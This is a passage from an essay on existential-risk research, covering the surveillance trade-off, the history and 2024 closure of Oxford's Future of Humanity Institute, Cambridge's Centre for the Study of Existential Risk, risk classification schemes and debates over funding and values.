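Rakić and Ćirković think technology will make future tyrannies harder to overthrow than past ones. Tiny cameras could abolish private space. Genetic screening could keep critics out of important jobs, and longer lives could spare a dictatorship the crisis that usually follows the dictator's death. As a third way, they recommend voluntary enhancement, which should teach people to think further ahead and respect one another's liberty.

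Voluntary enhancement is an attractive answer to slow problems such as climate change, where a majority with better motives could change the law and a few selfish people would do little damage, but it is a poor answer to secret laboratories. Rakić and Ćirković themselves write that preventing such threats "seems impossible without a drastic expansion of surveillance". If so, they would still face the choice they want to escape, between accepting the surveillance and accepting some risk from anyone who refuses enhancement.

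Accepting some risk of catastrophe may be reasonable, even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future. Suppose that a worldwide surveillance system would remove a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 1.2 billion people, but add a 1 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. It would prevent 120 million deaths in expectation. If one in fifty such disasters would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, preventing the disaster would reduce existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, while the added chance of tyranny would increase it by 1 point. Under maxipok, we should then reject the system. If half of such disasters would ruin those prospects, the reduction would be 5 points, and we should accept it.

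These numbers are invented too, but they show why Bostrom's low threshold for devastation matters. A disaster that humanity would survive can strongly justify surveillance if we count the people it would kill, but only weakly if we count mainly later generations. Someone who counts mainly later generations should also especially fear any power that a bad government could keep forever.

Bostrom recommends starting with measures that carry much less of this danger. Governments could run background checks on people who work in certain laboratories, track key materials, require suppliers to know their customers and protect whistleblowers. He warns that these would guard against only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

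## The research centres and their agendas

Many of the arguments described so far came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. Ord, Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt also worked there. Its researchers estimated the upper limit on natural extinction risk, warned about flawed risk calculations and proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis. A centre at Cambridge has studied the same dangers since 2012, but it usually starts from particular hazards and the people who could do something about them.

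### Nineteen years at Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes this gift as the university's largest up to then. Bostrom had heard about Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, one of the two philosophers behind the concept of ultimate harm. Savulescu thus helped start the Future of Humanity Institute, the best-known centre for existential risk. A small part of the gift paid a few people there for three years.

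At first the institute worked closely with Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which Savulescu directed. The two shared offices and, from 2006 to 2008, a project on human enhancement funded by the European Union. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that staff sometimes had to research less important subjects to pay the bills. By about 2010 the staff had concluded that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than global catastrophes and artificial intelligence, and most of them moved on. Persson and Savulescu published the term "ultimate harm" in 2011, when the institute was losing interest in enhancement, the subject that had led them to the term.

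Bostrom wanted clever people to have as few distractions as possible. His researchers had no teaching duties and came under less and less pressure to publish in the usual journals. They would pick a question that hardly anyone was studying, try to show that progress was possible, and hand it over once other researchers took an interest. They used philosophy and mathematics far more than experiments.

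In 2010, Sandberg, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a result known as the "anthropic shadow". Because only survivors can study their own past, a disaster that usually kills everyone will be rare in their records even if it is common. In an invented example, half of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten. People survive on 50 of the 500 planets that were hit and on the 500 that were not, so only about 9 per cent of the 550 surviving planets have the disaster in their records, although the true chance was 50 per cent. If the disaster killed everyone only one time in ten, it would be in the records of 47 per cent of the surviving planets, which is close to the true figure. A reassuring record is therefore least reliable for dangers that leave no survivors.

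In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which is the institute's best-known work. AI safety was soon one of the institute's main subjects. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to start a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI, and the programme grew into the institute's largest team.

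The book also changed the institute's finances. According to Sandberg's figures, the institute received a little over £4 million up to 2016, about 60 per cent of it from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had funded. The insurer Amlin and private donors each gave about 20 per cent. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then gave £1.6 million in 2017. A year later, Open Philanthropy and a sister organisation promised up to £13.3 million, with £6 million up front, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). This pledge was about three times what the institute had received from its earlier backers in a decade. The money let researchers choose their own subjects but made the institute depend heavily on one foundation.

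Shortly before the Covid pandemic the institute had about 40 staff. Members gave evidence to the British parliament, and Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General on existential risk and future generations.

### Two accounts of a closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, so a large part of the £13.3 million was never spent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

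The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement blames "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation". One administrator counted 308 emails to get a single small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. During the first wave of Covid, the institute's researchers ran a forecasting project and wanted to extend it worldwide. A donor offered the money, but the university couldn't easily accept it, partly because it would have paid for outside programmers, and the extension never happened.

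The university has said much less. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied with a short statement saying that it regularly reviews how best to organise research and had decided to close the institute after such a review. The statement also praised the institute's contribution to the field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

Some former members think the institute was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once administered it, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without filling in risk assessments, and the faculty paid the monthly charges on a SIM card that somebody had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel. In his 2021 resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for neglecting his staff and the university. The institute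 also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which staff say was badly received.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He had learned that a critic was about to make it public. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it didn't consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university later assured him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email certainly didn't start the quarrel, since the hiring freeze had begun more than two years before he published it.

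Most of the evidence comes from former staff, because the university has said very little. But dislike of the subject can't be the whole explanation, since the same faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which asked similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style and outlived Bostrom's institute. A slow faculty and an institute that wouldn't keep its paperwork in order could together have led to the closure without anyone setting out to destroy the institute.

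Much of the work continues elsewhere. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Forethought, which published MacAskill and Assadi's case against maxipok in 2026, is probably the closest successor to Bostrom's institute in its interest in priorities. Its researchers mostly study how the world might get through the arrival of very advanced AI, including the danger that a small group could use it to seize power. This is a narrower range than that of Bostrom's institute, which also worked on subjects such as insurance.

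### Cambridge

Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Ó hÉigeartaigh came from Oxford as its first executive director. The founders, quoted on the centre's *About us* page, wanted to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards making sure that humanity has a long-term future. The first postdoctoral researchers started in 2015.

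The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge studies biological, environmental and AI risks, and how to manage extreme technological risks in general. Its *Events* page lists newer programmes on global systemic risk and global justice. Where an Oxford philosopher might have asked how much a one per cent reduction in the risk from engineered viruses is worth, researchers at Cambridge are more likely to ask which laboratory techniques will soon make such viruses easier to build, and which officials need to know.

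The centre has brought such people together in more than thirty workshops, on subjects including the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. It says that workshops it helped to organise at the Vatican contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, an account of the centre's influence, says that its work has led governments and AI companies to pay more attention to existential risk and to introduce measures against it. Both accounts come from Cambridge itself. It is very hard to tell what a government would have done without a particular workshop, and Oxford's claims about its own influence have the same weakness.

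One of the centre's methods is horizon scanning, a way of noticing developments before they become urgent. In a typical scan, each expert proposes a few developments that most people have overlooked. Everyone scores the whole list privately, meets to argue about it, and then scores it again. The scoring is private because otherwise the most senior person tends to decide the result. A scan of biological engineering that the centre helped to run produced a list of 20 issues in 2017. A government can use such a list to decide where to look, but the list contains no probabilities and can't include anything that none of the participants had heard of.

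The centre is still active and now belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023. It has started a one-year master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, and the university is taking applications for October 2027. In July 2026 the centre advertised for someone to help teach the course (University of Cambridge, *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*, 2026). The planned options include health protection, biosecurity and governance (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*). The university also offers a doctorate in the subject. A degree is a change for the field, because for most of its history people came to it from philosophy, physics or computing and learned the rest from colleagues. Whether the master's produces better research will depend on how much settled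 knowledge there is to teach.

The Cambridge centre has had several donors. Tallinn is a patron as well as a founder, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation has backed the project on extreme technological risk. In April 2024 a member of staff won a grant from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, for work on testing AI systems.

### Sorting disasters by what they break

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by what humanity loses. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 paper by Avin, Wintle, Rees and three other Cambridge researchers, instead sorts disasters by how they would happen: which system that people depend on would break, how the damage would spread round the world, and why nobody would have prevented or contained it.

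They call a system critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Their list begins with the physical conditions for life and goes up through cells and organs to ecosystems, food supplies and health services. Damage to the systems at the bottom kills people directly. The systems at the top keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks, so losing them can do more harm than the event that disabled them.

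The failure of a system in one region becomes a global catastrophe only if the damage spreads. If the harvest fails in one country, for example, others can usually send food. Avin and colleagues distinguish several ways damage can spread. Dust and poisons drift through air and water. Viruses, computer worms and ideas replicate. Airports and the internet carry many kinds of things much faster than they would spread naturally. The worst cases combine these, as when a replicating virus also travels by aeroplane.

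People can fail to stop a disaster at different levels. A laboratory worker may misjudge a danger, her employer may have cut the safety staff, and no international body may have the power to inspect the building. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

The table follows three disasters through the scheme. The failures in the nuclear row are added here as an illustration.

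| Disaster | What breaks | How the damage spreads | What went wrong beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | Food supply, because dust blocks sunlight | Dust in the atmosphere | Nobody had the technology to deflect it |
| Nuclear war | Food supply, because smoke blocks sunlight | Smoke in the atmosphere | Diplomacy failed, or someone believed a false alarm |
| Pathogen escaping from a laboratory | The human body | The pathogen copies itself and travels with people | Careless work, too few staff, weak inspection |

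Asteroid impacts, nuclear wars and very large volcanic eruptions could all starve people by darkening the sky, though they have different causes and different experts study them. Each danger alone might seem too unlikely to justify research into growing food with little sunlight, but the case for it is stronger when the dangers are considered together. Sandberg joined the board of ALLFED, a charity that works on this problem.

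Avin and colleagues colour each box in their main table by the number of disasters that could damage a given system in a given way. This helps to find overlaps, but a count can mislead when some disasters are much more likely than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a sunless decade this century is 2 per cent from nuclear war, 0.1 per cent from a volcano and 0.001 per cent from an asteroid. Adding the natural disasters raises the total from 2 to about 2.1 per cent. The case for emergency food would then rest almost entirely on nuclear war, and a box with all three disasters would be hardly more important than a box with nuclear war alone. The researchers accept that the decision must also depend on probability, cost and effectiveness.

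Their table also leaves out failures of prevention, because each type of disaster covers too many cases. A pandemic that began because nobody was monitoring farm animals needs a different remedy from one that began in a laboratory, even if the virus is the same. They hoped other scientists would help fill in the rest.

In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Sandberg and Max Daniel at Oxford divided the defences against extinction more simply, into preventing a disaster from starting, responding before it becomes global, and making sure that someone survives it. If the chances that these defences fail are, in order, 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000, and halving any one of them halves the total. Under this approach, money is best spent wherever halving a chance costs least. The scheme explains less than the Cambridge one about how a disaster happens, but it is easier to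 use for setting a budget.

### A think tank and a campaigner

Seth Baum, who warned that a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, in 2011. The institute uses methods from engineering and insurance. To study the chance of nuclear war, its researchers listed 14 ways one could begin and 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They have also studied how one disaster could set off another. For example, if countries were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and a war or pandemic stopped the flights, decades of postponed warming would arrive within a few years, when people were least able to cope with it.

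The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, is as much a funder and campaigner as a research centre. Elon Musk gave it $10 million at the beginning. In 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico, with help from the Cambridge centre, that led to an open letter on AI safety with thousands of signatures. That year it also gave $1.8 million to researchers at Bostrom's institute. It is probably best known for another open letter, from March 2023, that called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, but the letter made the subject front-page news.

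A few people were involved in several of the centres. Tallinn helped to found the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Musk gave money to the Future of Life Institute and to Bostrom's institute, and sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. This overlap may have been unavoidable in a new field with little public money, but it worried some of the people working in it.

### Whose values, whose money

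In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, of the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, of the Cambridge centre, published *Democratising Risk*. They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, totalism and strong longtermism (roughly, the view that the most important thing about our choices can be their effects on the distant future). They think this approach shaped the field's definitions and still dominates its most popular books.

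This set of beliefs is unusual. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under 24 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, and only some consequentialists are totalists. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may be true, but they are concerned that people with unusual values are helping to decide which risks the rest of humanity should run.

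Cremer and Kemp's best example concerns AI. Ord considers it the greatest danger of the next hundred years, yet in *The Precipice* he recommends research into making advanced AI safe rather than a halt to building it. Cremer and Kemp note that researchers are much more willing to restrict dangerous experiments on viruses. They suspect this is because advanced AI, unlike deadlier viruses, is part of the future transhumanists hope for. This is a guess about motives, and another possible explanation is that a ban on deadlier viruses is easier to get because fewer companies make money from them. Cremer and Kemp say nobody has argued for this explanation convincingly, but they don't show that it is wrong.

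Cremer and Kemp also argue that Ord's plan is circular. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then spend a long time reflecting on what its potential is. But if an existential risk is a threat to our potential, we can't tell whether we are safe until we know what that potential is. They acknowledge that we can begin with extinction and nuclear winter, which nearly everyone would reject. I couldn't say that nearly everyone would reject a future without space settlement, or one without industry, so the circularity is still a problem in those cases.

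By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophes, by Cremer and Kemp's count. In a forum post about the reception of their paper *Democratising Risk*, Cremer writes that senior scholars tried to stop its publication because they feared it would offend donors. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. The pair had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Cremer says that she and Kemp lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that she doesn't know whether the fears about donors were justified.

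Several donors replied under the post. MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help fund detailed criticism of longtermism. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the foundation's anger "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of another fund said he would like to pay for such work. These replies are good evidence that the donors didn't want to punish critics, but a researcher whose salary depends on one foundation may still keep quiet even if nobody threatens her.

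Among the critics, one reader complained that Cremer and Kemp often assert that there is a case against the dominant approach, add a citation or two and move on. The reader also pointed out that they call for more democracy without discussing how future generations could take part. This is a serious gap because the people who would lose most from a permanent catastrophe can't vote. But a handful of philosophers at Oxford can't claim to represent those people either, and a wider group would at least be more likely to notice when somebody's idea of a good future was peculiar.

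The sharpest exchange was about a future without industry. Cremer and Kemp had written that it is unclear why people who value virtue, freedom or equality would find such a future abhorrent. One reader replied that almost half of all children would die in it. Another defended Cremer and Kemp, saying they meant only that the judgement depends on one's moral views. It may, but this was a poor example, because it's hard to think of a moral view on which the deaths of so many children wouldn't count heavily.

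The criticism has entered the field. The paper reappeared in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which also includes Beard and Torres's history. Students on Cambridge's new course are supposed to learn to judge proposals from different ethical perspectives and to recognise "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices". This is close to what Cremer and Kemp asked for, though nobody can say how much of it is due to them.

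### One hazard at a time

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can separate existential risks from other global catastrophes as neatly as Bostrom and Ord do. Economists struggle to forecast a country's output a year ahead, and it would take far more knowledge of how societies work to say that humanity's long-term prospects would survive a pandemic that killed a tenth of its people.

They would like more attention to the framework of Liu and colleagues, who in 2018 divided a risk into the hazard, people's vulnerability to it and their exposure to it. An earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses make people vulnerable to it, and living on the fault line exposes them. The same earthquake can kill many more people in one city than in another, so studying the hazard alone is not enough to understand the risk. By May 2021, Liu and colleagues' paper had 24 citations, while Bostrom's two main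 papers on existential risk had 1,046 between them.

The case for studying whole systems is strongest where one failure causes another. Suppose two regions that grow much of the world's grain each have a 5 per cent chance of a ruined harvest in a given year. If the harvests are independent, both fail in one year out of 400. Now suppose that when the first fails, panicking governments ban exports of grain and fertiliser, which raises the second region's chance of failure to 50 per cent. Both then fail in one year out of 40, even though the weather is no worse. Researchers who studied only droughts would miss nine-tenths of the danger, and might also miss the cheapest remedy, which could be an agreement to keep trading.

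Oxford researchers paid more attention to indirect and systemic risks than their critics sometimes suggest. Ord distinguishes direct risks from "risk factors" that make an existential catastrophe more likely, though Cremer and Kemp think this distinction is too sharp. Between 2013 and 2016 Bostrom's institute worked with Amlin on a systemic problem in insurance. Most insurers used the same few catastrophe models, so a mistake in one could bankrupt many insurers at once, much as shared errors had spread through the banks before 2008. Sandberg describes the project as useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute passed it on to others.

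Coefficient Giving, the main funder, has also moved some way towards the critics' position. It argues that a disaster far short of extinction could harm the long-term future, because nobody really understands what drives the progress of civilisation and no past event has killed a substantial fraction of the world's people. Survivors might lose the habits and institutions that science depends on, or face a more dangerous political situation. If that is right, preventing very large disasters competes less with preventing existential ones than Bostrom's warnings about "feel-good projects" imply.

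But studying systems has drawbacks. A researcher who tries to follow every connection may never reach a recommendation, and it helps to know about specific hazards when deciding whether to buy vaccines or dismantle warheads. The systemic approach is also probably most useful for studying the collapse of civilisation, because cascades seem less likely to cause extinction. Failed harvests, closed borders and wars could bring down governments everywhere, but they would probably spare islanders who grow their own food. The study of single hazards therefore remains indispensable for understanding extinction.

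The Cambridge classification falls between the two. It starts from familiar hazards, but researchers using it must also identify which systems those hazards would damage and how the damage would spread. It is weaker on how one system's failure causes another's, which the centre's newer programme on global systemic risk is meant to address.

### What the centres want to prevent

Neither university's centre defines its purpose in terms of ultimate harm. Sandberg describes existential risk, one of the Oxford institute's core subjects, much as Bostrom does. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says it studies risks that could lead to "human extinction or civilisational collapse".

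Cambridge and Bostrom both use the term "existential risk", but they define it slightly differently. Cambridge's definition includes a collapse from which civilisation later recovers, which Bostrom's excludes. It leaves out a civilisation that stays comfortable but permanently stops advancing, and a permanent tyranny under which cities still function, though Cambridge researchers would probably still study such a tyranny.

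The term "ultimate harm" is probably absent from these agendas partly because Persson and Savulescu introduced it while arguing for moral bioenhancement, which none of the centres has made a priority, and partly because it is of little use in their work. Someone comparing a stock of emergency food with a better system for detecting outbreaks needs to know how many people each would save and whether civilisation would recover, but not whether the surviving animals would have lives worth living.
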